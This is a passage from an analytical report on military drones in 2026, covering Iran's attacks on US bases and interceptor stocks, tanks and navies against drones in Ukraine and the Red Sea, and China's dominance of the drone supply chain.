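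Damaging a radar can help Iran more than destroying a fighter. A Patriot battery cannot aim its missiles without its radar, so a drone that disables the radar makes the next attack easier. An Iranian spokesman claimed that Iran hit six Patriot radars between July 8 and July 22. Central Command did not respond to the claim.

The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion by June 29, including $22.3 billion for munitions and $3.7 billion for lost equipment but excluding base repairs. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* included base damage and higher fuel prices and estimated about $40 billion. At $35,000 each, Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost about $154 million, less than half a percent of the Pentagon's figure. This comparison overstates the drones' cost advantage, because the American spending also covered the bombing of Iran and defense against its missiles.

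### The drain on interceptors

Two American systems, Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), provided most of the defense against Iran's ballistic missiles. Patriot protects a small area such as an air base, while THAAD intercepts missiles much higher up and covers a wider area. Each THAAD interceptor costs $12.7 million.

In April, CSIS estimated that 39 days of fighting had used up 1,060 to 1,430 of America's roughly 2,330 Patriot interceptors (45 to 61 percent) and 190 to 290 of its 360 THAAD interceptors (53 to 81 percent), as Uncrowned Armory reports. By late July, 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained, about a third of the prewar stock, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

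CSIS raised its estimate of the prewar THAAD stock from 360 interceptors to 452, and put the number left in July at 234 to 278. The United States had therefore used somewhat less than half of them, even after the renewed fighting, rather than up to 80 percent as estimated earlier. Replacing what the United States used in the war will still take until the end of 2029, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. That delay matters most if it has to fight China before then.

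Max Boot, a historian at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a higher number for the Patriots. He writes that the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 in the first 16 days (*The Iran War's Hard Lessons*). Missiles fired by the Gulf states, which also own Patriots, probably account for the difference.

Drones caused only part of this drain. THAAD interceptors, whose price Boot contrasts with that of a $35,000 drone, cannot hit drones because drones fly far too low. Every THAAD interceptor that the United States fired at Iranian weapons was therefore aimed at ballistic missiles. Patriots can shoot down drones, and sometimes did because cheaper defenses were scarce, but none of these estimates separates the Patriots fired at drones from those fired at missiles.

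The July attacks in Jordan show how drones and ballistic missiles work together. Iran sent waves of both at one American base for five straight days. The defenders used up Patriot interceptors on each wave, and on the fifth day a missile got through and killed the three soldiers. More than 100 other troops were wounded in Jordan that week, and several aircraft were damaged, according to Schmitt and Cooper.

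The base fired interceptors faster than it could replace them, so Iran's smaller attacks over five days had much the same result as one of Hughes's oversized salvos. The United States still owned about 800 Patriot interceptors at the time, but they had to cover many bases, and the Pentagon wanted to keep some for other wars.

American forces had also begun to ration their interceptors. The official who spoke to The Intercept said they let some missiles and drones through if a hit seemed unlikely to endanger American lives. This saves interceptors but leaves buildings and equipment exposed, and it depends on guessing correctly where each weapon will land.

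In late July the United States abruptly suspended its bombing. The Intercept attributes this partly to worry about interceptor stocks and partly to a reported shortage of targets in Iran. If interceptor stocks were a major reason, Iran's attacks had made the United States less willing to keep bombing. A shortage of targets would mean that the bombing was largely finished anyway.

### The case that American forces did well

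The most favorable account comes from JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. It credits American forces with making more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, eliminating 82 percent of Iran's air defenses and 85 percent of its defense industrial sites, and sinking or disabling most of its warships. It says Israel struck another 4,000 targets and both air forces flew over Iran almost at will. Boot, who is much more critical of the war, agrees on the scale of the attack and says American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month.

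JINSA points out that Iran shot down two crewed American aircraft in those 38 days, while the United States lost 42 in the 43 days of the 1991 Gulf War. But American aircraft flew only about 10,200 sorties against Iran, while the coalition flew more than 100,000 in 1991. Losses per sortie therefore fell by only about half, assuming both totals count the same kinds of flight. JINSA's figure of two also leaves out the Reapers and the aircraft damaged on the ground.

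JINSA calls the American military "proficient, though not exceptional" at defending against drones. It says American and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 Iranian drones, which is more than the 4,400 one-way attack drones the Washington Institute thinks Iran launched before the ceasefire. JINSA's count may include small reconnaissance drones, or defenders may have counted some drones twice. In both accounts, most drones never reached their targets.

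Chris Park of CSIS reached a similar judgment in late July, after the deaths in Jordan, calling the air defense campaign "largely successful" in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they did not slow American operations. The US Air Force defines air superiority as enough control of the air to operate "without prohibitive interference from air and missile threats." By that definition, the United States had air superiority over Iran even while Iranian drones were hitting its bases.

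The share of Iran's drone force that the bombing destroyed is less certain. At the end of March, Central Command said it had damaged or destroyed two-thirds of the production sites and about half of the stockpiles, launchers and crews. News reports at the time said American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only a third of the drone force. Later military estimates went up to 85 percent of the arsenal and its industry. The bombing got heavier in the last week before the ceasefire, so both the low and the high estimates could have been right when officials made them. But "damaged or destroyed" covers anything from a burned-out factory to one with a hole in its roof. The Washington Institute also expects Iran to rebuild its drone industry faster than its missile industry.

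Iran's later attacks suggest that the highest estimate was too optimistic. By late July Iran had fired between 8,000 and 9,000 drones and missiles, according to the official who spoke to The Intercept. If Foreign Affairs' count is right, about 6,600 of those came before the ceasefire, so Iran would have launched at least another 1,400 after the United States had supposedly wrecked most of its drone force. That pace was much slower than in March, which fits a force that was badly damaged but still able to fight.

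### How much of Iran's leverage came from drones?

Russia launched more than 10,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in nearly the same weeks, and Ukraine stopped about the same share as the Gulf's defenders did. Roughly 1,000 drones got through in Ukraine and 440 in the Gulf, yet the Gulf attacks did far more harm to the world economy. Together with its missiles, Iran's drones reduced Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 percent, raised commodity prices worldwide and stopped commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

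The drones were similar and the interception rates were about equal, so the difference must come mostly from the targets Iran could reach. The Gulf's ports, refineries and gas plants are within 100 to 300 kilometers of Iranian launch sites, and much of the world depends on them. A country with the same drones but no such targets nearby would have had much less leverage over the United States.

Iran could use the strait to apply pressure without hitting many ships, because a shipping company will keep its tankers in port if it thinks a few of them might be struck. Iran had threatened this traffic long before it built Shaheds, and in the 1980s it attacked tankers with mines, missiles and small boats. It could probably have closed the strait in 2026 without drones, but they made it easier to keep up the threat under bombardment because Iran could hide and replace them more easily than its larger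 missiles.

Ballistic missiles did more harm than drones at defended bases. They killed the three soldiers in Jordan, damaged the jets there in September and forced the United States to use up its THAAD interceptors. They arrive within minutes and hit harder than a Shahed, and cheap interceptors cannot stop them. Drones did their worst damage where protection was thin, as at Port Shuaiba, and elsewhere they helped the missiles by locating targets and drawing fire. If Iran had possessed only drones, American bases could have relied much more on guns, jammers and cheap interceptors, and saved their Patriots.

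Boot sees the war as another case of American tactical success failing to produce the political result the president wanted. The bombing did not bring down Iran's government or secure its stock of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Drones explain little of that failure, since air campaigns had often failed to topple governments before Shahed drones existed. But they help explain the harm to American forces and the countries hosting them, because Iran could keep attacking both after it lost control of its airspace.

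In early December neither side had forced the other to give in. Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. American forces had redirected at least 163 vessels under the blockade and destroyed two Iranian sea drones that were laying mines. Over several months, they had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying about two billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf. Iran therefore could not keep the strait closed against the US Navy. But attackers struck at or near tankers in the region five times between December 4 and December 6, and the escorts had no end date.

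## Are tanks, warships and crewed aircraft becoming obsolete?

The American warships and fighters guarding tankers near the Strait of Hormuz cost thousands of times as much as the drones Iran can send against them. The price difference makes these platforms tempting targets, but not obsolete. A platform is obsolete when something else does its job better for the price. Péria-Peigné (2025) applies this test to tanks in *Main Battle Tank*, a study for the French institute Ifri. A Ukrainian soldier told him that infantrymen are at least as vulnerable to drones as tanks are, and no army plans to do without infantry.

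A platform that loses its main role can also remain useful in others. Aircraft carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships in the Second World War, but navies used the remaining battleships to shell coasts and defend fleets until 1992, according to the Modern War Institute's *From Relic to Relevance*. Earlier predictions that cheap craft would replace large ships were wrong. In the late nineteenth century, a group of French naval thinkers expected swarms of torpedo boats to defeat Britain's battleships, as the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* recounts. Navies responded with the "torpedo boat destroyer," a larger ship built to hunt the boats. Today's destroyers descend from it.

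### Counting destroyed vehicles

Estimates of the share of vehicles that drones destroy in Ukraine range from 10 percent to about 70 percent, largely because they differ in which drones and losses they include. Mandle's figure of 10 to 15 percent covers only FPV drones. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, put the share at 60 to 70 percent, but that figure covers all tactical drones and all kinds of Russian equipment, damaged as well as destroyed.

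Estimates of the drones' share of tank losses are also high. In the spring of 2024 a NATO official said FPV drones had helped destroy more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks Ukraine had recently eliminated, according to Fakty's *More than two-thirds of Russian tanks destroyed by FPV drones* (2024). Ukraine was short of artillery shells at the time, which raised the drones' share. Péria-Peigné, who interviewed Ukrainian and European soldiers and officials, puts the drones' share of destroyed tanks at 50 percent in 2025.

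As with casualties, the number of tank losses attributed to drones depends heavily on how credit is assigned. Péria-Peigné describes the drones of the war's first two years as "scavengers" more than "hunters," since they often burned tanks that crews had already abandoned. Burning these tanks still mattered, because an abandoned tank may otherwise be recovered and returned to service. His interviewees estimated that the two armies recovered between a third and a half of damaged tanks and either repaired them or used them for parts.

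Counting damaged equipment as destroyed inflates the total in the same way. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russia had repaired many of the rest. The low estimate therefore understates drones' contribution, and the high estimates include much equipment that returned to the front.

Estimates also differ on how many drones it takes to stop a tank. Tech Wars' *Pressure on the Tank?*, a newsletter from June 2026, estimates three to ten or more. Péria-Peigné says it almost always takes dozens, and more than 50 for some "turtle tanks," which Russian crews cover with a shell of metal sheeting. At $500 each, 50 drones cost $25,000, while a new Russian T-90M tank costs at least $3 million. The guided antitank missiles of the 1960s were also far cheaper than tanks, but armies kept their tanks.

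### What armies have done with their tanks

Russia lost 1,400 tanks in 2024, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (cited in European Security & Defence, 2025). It then largely stopped exposing its remaining tanks. Watling reports that Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the front between August 1 and 24, 2025. In May 2023, Ukrainian surveillance had detected 470 in the south alone.

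The strongest evidence that tanks are obsolete is that Russia seemed to take ground more effectively when it relied on them less. It captured more ground in 2025 than in 2024, even though it used far fewer tanks. Its soldiers advanced on foot, on motorcycles and occasionally on horseback.

But Russia suffered very heavy infantry casualties to take that ground. Few governments would accept such losses, and an American one certainly would not. Russia was also running out of tanks. Its factories build perhaps 200 to 300 new ones a year, and it had made up the shortfall by refurbishing Soviet tanks from storage, some more than 50 years old. Shortage and danger both kept tanks away from the front, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. In October 2025, Russia resumed assaults with as many as 20 armored vehicles.

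Ukraine still keeps about one company of tanks in each brigade, and one of their two main uses is as artillery. Crews hide a tank several kilometers behind the front, fire at targets up to 12 kilometers away that they cannot see, and move before drones find them. A Ukrainian tank commander told BusinessWorld in February 2026 that his T-72 stayed hidden and that the tank battles of the war's early years had become nearly impossible. Tanks cause only about 5 percent of tank losses, so Ukrainian crews have little use for many of the antitank shells that Western countries supplied.

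The other use of tanks is in small assaults, where a few of them drive up with the infantry, destroy the positions that fire on them and draw drones away from the soldiers. With added protection, a tank can take 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones and still be repairable. Watling met a platoon that had used the same four captured Russian tanks for more than a year, though drones hit them between two and 12 times in each operation. Its mechanics regularly replaced the outer armor. Ukrainian commanders therefore value tanks that are easy to repair and find Western models too heavy and complicated. That should concern the US Army, whose latest M1 Abrams weighs about 68 metric tons.

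Robots are taking over parts of the tank's work. A Ukrainian robot that costs about $20,000 can clear mines, and others carry machine guns. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had captured an enemy position using only uncrewed machines for the first time in the war, though the position was probably small. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade says one of its armed robots held an intersection for about 45 days with no soldiers there. If robots can regularly capture positions from determined defenders, the case for crewed tanks will be much weaker. So far they cannot break through a defended line and keep advancing. That is still the tank's most important job, although tanks now rarely manage it either.

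A NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 suggests how badly an unprepared army could do against drones. About ten Ukrainian drone operators, playing the enemy, "destroyed" 17 armored vehicles in half a day. Two retired Canadian officers argue in the Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* that vehicles moving in dense columns with little concealment will always suffer such losses. They may be right, but the exercise showed that some NATO troops still moved that way after three years of war in Ukraine.

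European governments are still buying tanks. Germany has ordered 123 new Leopards, and Poland has bought 366 Abrams. Tech Wars reports that the US Army asked for $108 million to make its vehicles harder to destroy, including $92 million for metal cages. These purchases suggest that generals expect tanks to remain useful, but generals have been wrong about new weapons before.

### How Ukraine drove back the Black Sea Fleet

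Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, and it scuttled its only frigate to prevent Russia from capturing it. Russia's Black Sea Fleet blockaded Ukrainian ports, threatened to land troops near Odesa and fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine first fought back with missiles, then added drone boats in October 2022, when it used them to raid Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in Crimea. The table lists Ukraine's best-known successes against the fleet.

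| Ship | Date | Weapon | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moskva*, cruiser and flagship | April 2022 | Antiship missiles | At sea |
| *Minsk*, landing ship, and *Rostov-on-Don*, submarine (both badly damaged) | September 2023 | Cruise missiles | In dry dock at Sevastopol |
| *Novocherkassk*, landing ship | December 2023 | Cruise missiles | In port at Feodosia, Crimea |
| *Ivanovets*, missile boat | February 2024 | Drone boats | Off western Crimea |
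| *Tsezar Kunikov*, landing ship | February 2024 | Drone boats | Off southern Crimea |
| *Sergey Kotov*, patrol ship | March 2024 | Drone boats | Near the Kerch Strait |

Missiles destroyed the most valuable ship, the *Moskva*. Russia blamed a fire, but Ukrainian and American officials said two Neptune missiles hit it. The drone boats sank smaller ships. The largest of the three in the table, the *Tsezar Kunikov*, displaced about 4,000 tons, roughly a third as much as the *Moskva*.

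The boats were still cheap compared with the ships they sank. Ukraine's most used model, the Magura V5, is about 5.5 meters long, carries up to 320 kilograms of explosive and costs up to $300,000. Several usually attack together, and the later ones are aimed at the hole that the first one made. Even if Ukraine used ten boats to sink one ship, they would cost at most $3 million, and the ship would be worth many times more.

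In the fall of 2023 Russia moved most of its best ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, more than 300 kilometers to the east. Ukraine had reopened a shipping route along the western coast of the Black Sea in August, and its grain exports recovered. The Russian fleet could no longer blockade Ukraine's coast or land troops on it, but ships near Novorossiysk can still fire cruise missiles at Ukraine.

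In Posen's terms, Ukraine used drone boats to deny Russia command of the western Black Sea without gaining command itself. The boats cannot protect a convoy from missiles or put soldiers ashore. But Ukraine only needed to deny Russia command, and it did so for a small fraction of what a conventional fleet would have cost.

### The US Navy in the Red Sea and the Gulf

The US Navy faced similar weapons with very different results. In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began firing drones and missiles at Israel and then at ships in the Red Sea. American warships shot down most of those that threatened them, and the Houthis did not hit any of the warships. In the closest known call, in January 2024, a missile got within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's last-resort gun stopped it.

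This defense was expensive. The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, about 20 missiles of other types and 160 shells over 15 months. At roughly $2 million for an SM-2 and $4 million for an SM-6, those two types alone cost about $560 million. The strain also led to accidents. In December 2024, an American cruiser mistakenly shot down an American fighter. In April 2025, another fighter rolled off the carrier *Harry S. Truman* during a sharp turn, which officials said the ship made to avoid Houthi fire.

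Merchant ships were much easier targets. The Houthis sank four between early 2024 and July 2025, including the *Tutor*, which they hit with a drone boat. Most large shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead, and traffic through the southern Red Sea fell by more than half. The Navy kept its own ships safe but could not restore normal trade, which was its mission. A cheap weapon can therefore defeat a warship's purpose without hitting the ship. The warship is still not obsolete under Péria-Peigné's test, because nothing else could have protected the merchant ships better.

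The Navy has done more for trade in the war with Iran, where it has guided merchant ships out of the Gulf. It has also kept up its blockade of Iran's ports, whereas the Russian fleet had to give up its blockade of Ukraine after less than two years. But the war has worn the Navy down. *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that by May the Navy had used up several years' worth of Tomahawk cruise missiles and that a third carrier group was on its way to the region.

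### Why the two navies fared differently

American destroyers have long-range radars, several kinds of interceptor missile, and guns for any weapons that get past the interceptors. Figures in CSIS's *Why the Golden Fleet Will Sail* imply that each of the newest destroyers has 96 missile launch tubes. In one of the largest Houthi attacks, in January 2024, 18 drones and three missiles approached a group of American and British ships. Hughes's salvo equation suggests that 21 weapons were far too few to overwhelm the ships' defenses. The Red Sea record is therefore weak evidence of how such ships would fare against hundreds of missiles.

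Equipment is only part of the answer. The *Moskva* also carried long-range air defenses, but they seem to have done nothing to stop the two missiles. Analysts have suggested that some of its systems did not work or that the crew was not paying attention. American crews trained for these attacks before they deployed and stayed on alert for months.

Position mattered at least as much. Ukraine caught many Russian ships in port or close to it, and Sevastopol is only about 300 kilometers from the coast that Ukraine holds. American ships kept moving and could leave the area to rearm. A Magura can travel at about 42 knots, and a destroyer at more than 30. A Magura that starts 10 nautical miles behind a destroyer fleeing at 30 knots would need about 50 minutes to catch it, while the ship's guns and helicopters fired at it. It could reach an anchored ship from the same distance in about 14 minutes.

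Russia also could not replace its losses with ships from its other fleets, because Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to both sides' warships in 2022. Ukraine was also a more capable opponent than the Houthis. It had Western cruise missiles, Western intelligence on where Russian ships were, and engineers who redesigned the boats after each failure.

An opponent with many accurate missiles and good surveillance could put American ships in a position more like Russia's. Horowitz thinks China already can, and he calls American surface ships, including carriers, "profoundly vulnerable." He would keep them and add autonomous ships less than 200 feet long, which small yacht yards could build. A prototype called *Defiant* cost about $25 million before weapons and sensors, and a ship of that size could carry eight missiles.

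Twelve such ships could carry as many missiles as a destroyer with 96 tubes. They would cost $300 million, compared with about $2.5 billion for the destroyer, and an enemy would have to sink all 12 to eliminate the missiles. But the destroyer also has a powerful radar and sonar, and a crew that can search a suspicious vessel or put out a fire. Under Horowitz's plan, the small ships would be linked to larger ones that supply the targeting. The small ships could therefore do much of the destroyers' missile-carrying, but they would still need some destroyers. *Defiant* was only beginning sea trials in May 2026, and Horowitz concedes that earlier autonomous ships have not yet been shown to cope with jamming and cyberattacks.

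### Aircraft on the ground and in the air

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers inside Russia in what it called Operation Spider Web. Over 18 months it had smuggled 117 small drones into the country and hidden them in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks. Drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and Ukrainian pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks. The drones reached four bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

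The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion in damage. American officials told Reuters a few days later that the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite images showed about a dozen bombers destroyed or badly damaged, which is close to the American figure. Russia admitted only that some aircraft had caught fire. Part of the gap may come from what each side counted, since a hit can leave a small hole in a wing or burn out the whole aircraft, but the images do not support a claim that Ukraine destroyed 41.

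The SBU also said it had hit 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. If 41 aircraft were 34 percent, the fleet had about 120, and ten destroyed bombers would be about 8 percent of it. That is still a serious loss because Russia no longer builds the two main types, the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3. The attack followed the plan Hammes had set out years earlier for using small drones against parked aircraft.

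Spider Web did not make bombers obsolete. Within a week, Russian bombers took part in another large missile attack on Ukraine. The drones reached the bombers because the aircraft were parked in the open, at bases Russia had thought too remote to need much protection from small drones. Iran was able to damage American aircraft at Gulf bases because of the same weakness. Concrete shelters, nets, guns, guards and frequent moves between bases can reduce it. All of these cost much less than a new bomber, although a shelter big enough for one is expensive.

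A small drone poses little threat to a fast jet in flight because it can neither catch the jet nor climb to its altitude. But cheap machines can carry or guide weapons that can reach it. In May 2025 Ukrainian Magura boats shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters over the Black Sea, the first time drone boats had destroyed combat aircraft, according to The Reset's *Drone Wars*. The boats carried ordinary air-to-air missiles that Ukraine had adapted for launch from the sea, and Russian pilots now had to expect such missiles from a small boat in open water. Aircraft that patrol low over the sea to hunt drone boats face the greatest risk.

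### Where should the money go?

Boot concludes from the war with Iran that American reliance on expensive crewed platforms is "becoming an anachronism." He would spend much less on Abrams tanks, F-35 fighters and surface ships and much more on drones and defenses against them. In a New York Times podcast quoted in AlterNet's *US losing 'military dominance' in shocking new era of 'high-tech warfare'* (2026), Christian Brose predicts that the United States will lose many aircraft, ships and satellites in its next big war and will have to keep replacing them, so he favors cheaper, autonomous systems that factories can build quickly. Brose is president of Anduril, which makes such systems and would profit if the Pentagon took his advice. Even he doubts that robots alone could hold captured ground.

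A year earlier, Beaver (2025) had argued the opposite in *Drones Don't Render Traditional Weaponry Obsolete*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation. He wrote that many of the intended replacements were still 10 to 15 years from entering service in large numbers, and that a war with China could start sooner. He added that removing the pilot would not save much money, because an F-35 is expensive due to its engine, stealth, sensors and size, and a drone that could do everything an F-35 does would need all of them too.

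An F-35 costs roughly $80 million. The United States has copied the Shahed and used the copy against Iran. Each copy costs about $35,000, similar to the original, so the price of one F-35 could buy nearly 2,300 of them. That many drones could do far more damage to fuel tanks and radars at known locations than one fighter could on a single flight. But they could not shoot down enemy aircraft or search for a mobile missile launcher, and the fighter can fly again the next day. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that drones increasingly help advanced weapons reach their targets rather than replace them. A commander with both can use the cheap drones to exhaust enemy defenses before the fighters arrive.

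The copied Shahed also shows that Beaver's timetable was too pessimistic for simple weapons, though it may still be right for anything that could replace a fighter or a carrier. Beaver points out that China is building carriers and advanced fighters, and CSIS reports that Chinese destroyers are getting bigger. China's heavy spending on large platforms suggests that it does not consider them useless, but it is also buying drones, and it may want carriers mainly for operations far from Taiwan.

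The three items on Boot's list differ in how much the United States would lose by cutting them. American factories have built more than 10,000 Abrams tanks, and Péria-Peigné expects no program to replace the Abrams before 2040, so the Army could buy fewer new ones and still have plenty. The Navy had only 291 ships in May 2026, against a legal target of 355. If it stopped building destroyers before autonomous ships had been proven, it would have fewer ships for blockades and escorts and no replacements ready.

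## Does China's lead in making civilian drones give it a military advantage?

Replacing destroyers or tanks with cheap machines requires factories that can make those machines in huge numbers, and China has more such factories than any other country. It makes most of the world's civilian drones, and both armies in Ukraine build their drones largely from Chinese parts. In a war, China could turn its civilian plants to military work and refuse to sell parts to its enemies. But most of the drones these plants make are small and fly only a few miles, so China's lead in civilian drones does not automatically give it a military advantage.

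### Who makes how many?

Much of China's lead comes from one company, DJI of Shenzhen, which sells camera drones to hobbyists, film crews, builders and farmers. The China Project's *All the drone companies in China* (2021) put DJI's share of the world consumer market at 70 percent, as did Defense One (2024). The Hoover Institution puts its share of the commercial market for small drones at 76 percent.

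China's share of the U.S. drone market is usually given as 80 percent. The Next Web's *The US has banned the world’s best drones* attributes all of it to DJI. The number seems to come from the research firm Drone Industry Insights and to cover all Chinese makers, according to Inbox.lv's *China Catastrophically Outpaced the U.S. in the Drone War*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. The difference is small because DJI accounts for almost all Chinese sales in the country.

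Production figures are harder to compare because they count different things:

| Country | Drones | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 4.5 million a year | 2025 | FPV drones the government planned to buy |
| Ukraine | More than 7 million a year | 2026 | One-way attack drones it aims to make |
| Russia | 15,000 a day, or 5.5 million a year | Mid-2026 | FPV drones its companies can make, according to a deputy prime minister |
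| Russia | 7.3 million a year | 2026 | FPV drones it aims to make, according to Ukraine |
| China | 3.17 million a year | 2023 | Civilian drones delivered, with no stated minimum size |
| China | 500,000 a month, or 6 million a year | October 2026 | Output it could quickly reach, according to Bloomberg Intelligence |
| United States | 48,000 a year | Mid-2025 | Small multirotor drones from three leading makers |

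The Chinese count of 3.17 million is the one most likely to include toys. A vice minister of industry announced it, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024). An industry association in Shenzhen counted 2.9 million consumer drones in 2017, so either growth was slow or the two counts define a drone differently. China's statistics bureau reported that civilian drone output grew 37.3 percent in 2025, according to Seetao's *Drone production surges by 37.3%, leading a new wave in the industry* (2026). If output did not fall in 2024, and the bureau and the ministry count the same machines, China made at least 4.3 million in 2025.

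Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is an estimate of what China could do. It appears in *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary by the Russian newspaper Kommersant of a Bloomberg article about cheap military drones. Chinese companies were already delivering about 264,000 civilian drones a month in 2023, so the estimate assumes that China could nearly double that rate. That seems cautious, unless many of those drones were toys.

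The figure of 4.5 million drones for Ukraine began as a purchasing goal that the government announced in early 2025. Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a RUSI study of supply chains, calls it an indicator more than a firm number, but the Australian Army Research Centre gives it as actual production. For 2026, War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) cites an estimate that Ukraine is aiming for more than seven million. Ukrainian officials have said that allied money would let them build over 30 million drones and robots a year, according to Udinmwen's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026).

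First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov gave the daily Russian figure in an interview with Kommersant. *Russia's 15,000-Daily Drone Output Redefines Modern Warfare* (Cassie B., 2026) reports his claim that Russian companies needed a month to make that many in 2023. Both Russian figures may be too high, because Manturov had a reason to boast and Ukraine has a reason to sound the alarm. Even if the true number is half as large, Russia makes more than 50 times as many small drones as the three American companies did in 2025.

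Ukraine's drone production goal for 2026 is higher than the output Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China could quickly reach, even though Ukraine's economy is roughly a hundredth the size of China's. Ukraine can aim this high because assembling an FPV drone takes little more than a workbench, a soldering iron and some training. But most of the parts come from China, so the number of drones a country assembles is a poor guide to how many it could make if trade stopped.

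### A small drone, part by part

A quadcopter consists of a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a flight controller, a camera and a radio. Tollast interviewed 18 people who design, make or use small drones about the parts they struggle to buy outside China. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* examines the materials that go into those parts. The table combines findings from both sources with figures from The Next Web and War on the Rocks.

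| Part | China's position | Suppliers elsewhere | Price or delay outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Makes about 90% of the magnets | Motor makers in Australia and the United States; magnet makers in Japan, Europe and the United States | Magnets cost up to 10 times as much |
| Battery cells | Makes about 99% of the cells in civilian drones | Cell makers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; about 10 American battery companies | American orders take six months or more, against weeks |
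| Flight controllers | No reliable share; one Chinese brand long dominated in Ukraine | Ukraine, Taiwan and the United States; chips from Europe | About $180 with a speed controller, against $70 |
| Cameras | No reliable share; dominates germanium for thermal lenses | Sony of Japan; Ukraine, South Korea and the United States | Several times as much |
| Radios | No reliable share | 17 American companies; Taiwan | Video chips cost up to 10 times as much |

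A drone's motor sends current through coils of wire, which push against permanent magnets and spin the propeller. The strongest magnets in common use combine iron and boron with neodymium, a rare earth metal. CSIS says each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a quadcopter's four motors need 20 to 60 grams. Other countries mine some of the ore, but about two decades ago they let the later steps, which are more polluting and expensive, move to China.

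Almost anyone can build one motor, but making 10,000 identical ones at a set cost is hard, according to Allan Evans, who runs the American company Unusual Machines. Chinese manufacturers have spent 30 years learning to do it, he told Tollast.

Paying ten times as much for magnets would add little to the cost of a drone, because each one contains so little magnet material. If the magnets in a $500 drone cost $3 from a Chinese supplier, the higher price would add $27, or about 5 percent. Supply is the bigger problem. Tollast reports that American plants could meet only about 10 percent of the country's demand for these magnets in 2025, and drone makers have to compete for them with car companies and wind farms. He and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimated that the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have said they will buy could need 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. European producers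 expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, mostly for cars.

Batteries are probably the hardest part to replace. China refines about two-thirds of the world's lithium and makes more than 70 percent of the graphite material in battery electrodes, according to CSIS. Drones use the same kind of cells as electric cars, so China's huge car industry keeps cell prices down. Chinese researchers are also working on lithium-sulfur batteries, which could store much more energy for the same weight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) points out that this would let a drone fly farther or carry more, though the gains depend on whether a method researchers described in May 2026 works as they expect.

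The flight controller is a small computer that uses the pilot's commands and readings from motion sensors to work out how fast each motor should turn. Speed controllers then feed each motor the current it needs. Ukraine has started to assemble its own flight controllers, but some are close copies of those made by SpeedyBee, the Chinese brand it used to rely on, and use similar chips. The most common processor comes from STMicroelectronics, a European company that has moved some of its production to China to stay competitive.

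In a 2024 US government survey of about 200 companies, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants. A drone can therefore meet American rules on paper and still depend on chips from an unidentified Chinese factory.

Ordinary daylight cameras are easier to find outside China. Sony supplies cameras for several approved American and Canadian drones and is moving most of its camera production from China to Thailand. Thermal cameras, which let a drone find targets at night, are harder to find because their lenses often contain germanium, and China controls most of the supply. Ukraine makes a thermal camera, but it has only about one-seventh as many pixels as the cameras that experts consider good.

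American companies have long been strong in military radios but are weak in cheap ones, especially the chips that send live video to the pilot. Taiwanese firms pay up to ten times as much for these chips as DJI's Chinese suppliers charge for chips that DJI designed.

Together, these differences make American drones much more expensive. According to Inbox.lv, the Journal found that an American military quadcopter can cost more than $15,000, at least three times as much as a comparable Chinese one. Tollast's 2022 comparison gives almost the same ratio. The American Teal Golden Eagle cost $14,800 and DJI's Mavic 3T about $5,000. Both could fly for about 30 minutes and had thermal cameras of the same resolution. The Teal had a tougher body and stronger encryption, so part of the extra money bought useful features.

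### Turning civilian plants to military work

Some analysts expect China to switch its drone and car factories to military production, as American car companies did in the Second World War when they made bombers, tanks and engines. ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026) describes Liangping, a district of the city of Chongqing that has set aside 8,000 square kilometers of airspace for testing drones. Local officials are adapting car assembly lines to build civilian drones and buying parts from the city's car and motorcycle suppliers. The same lines could also make drones for an army.

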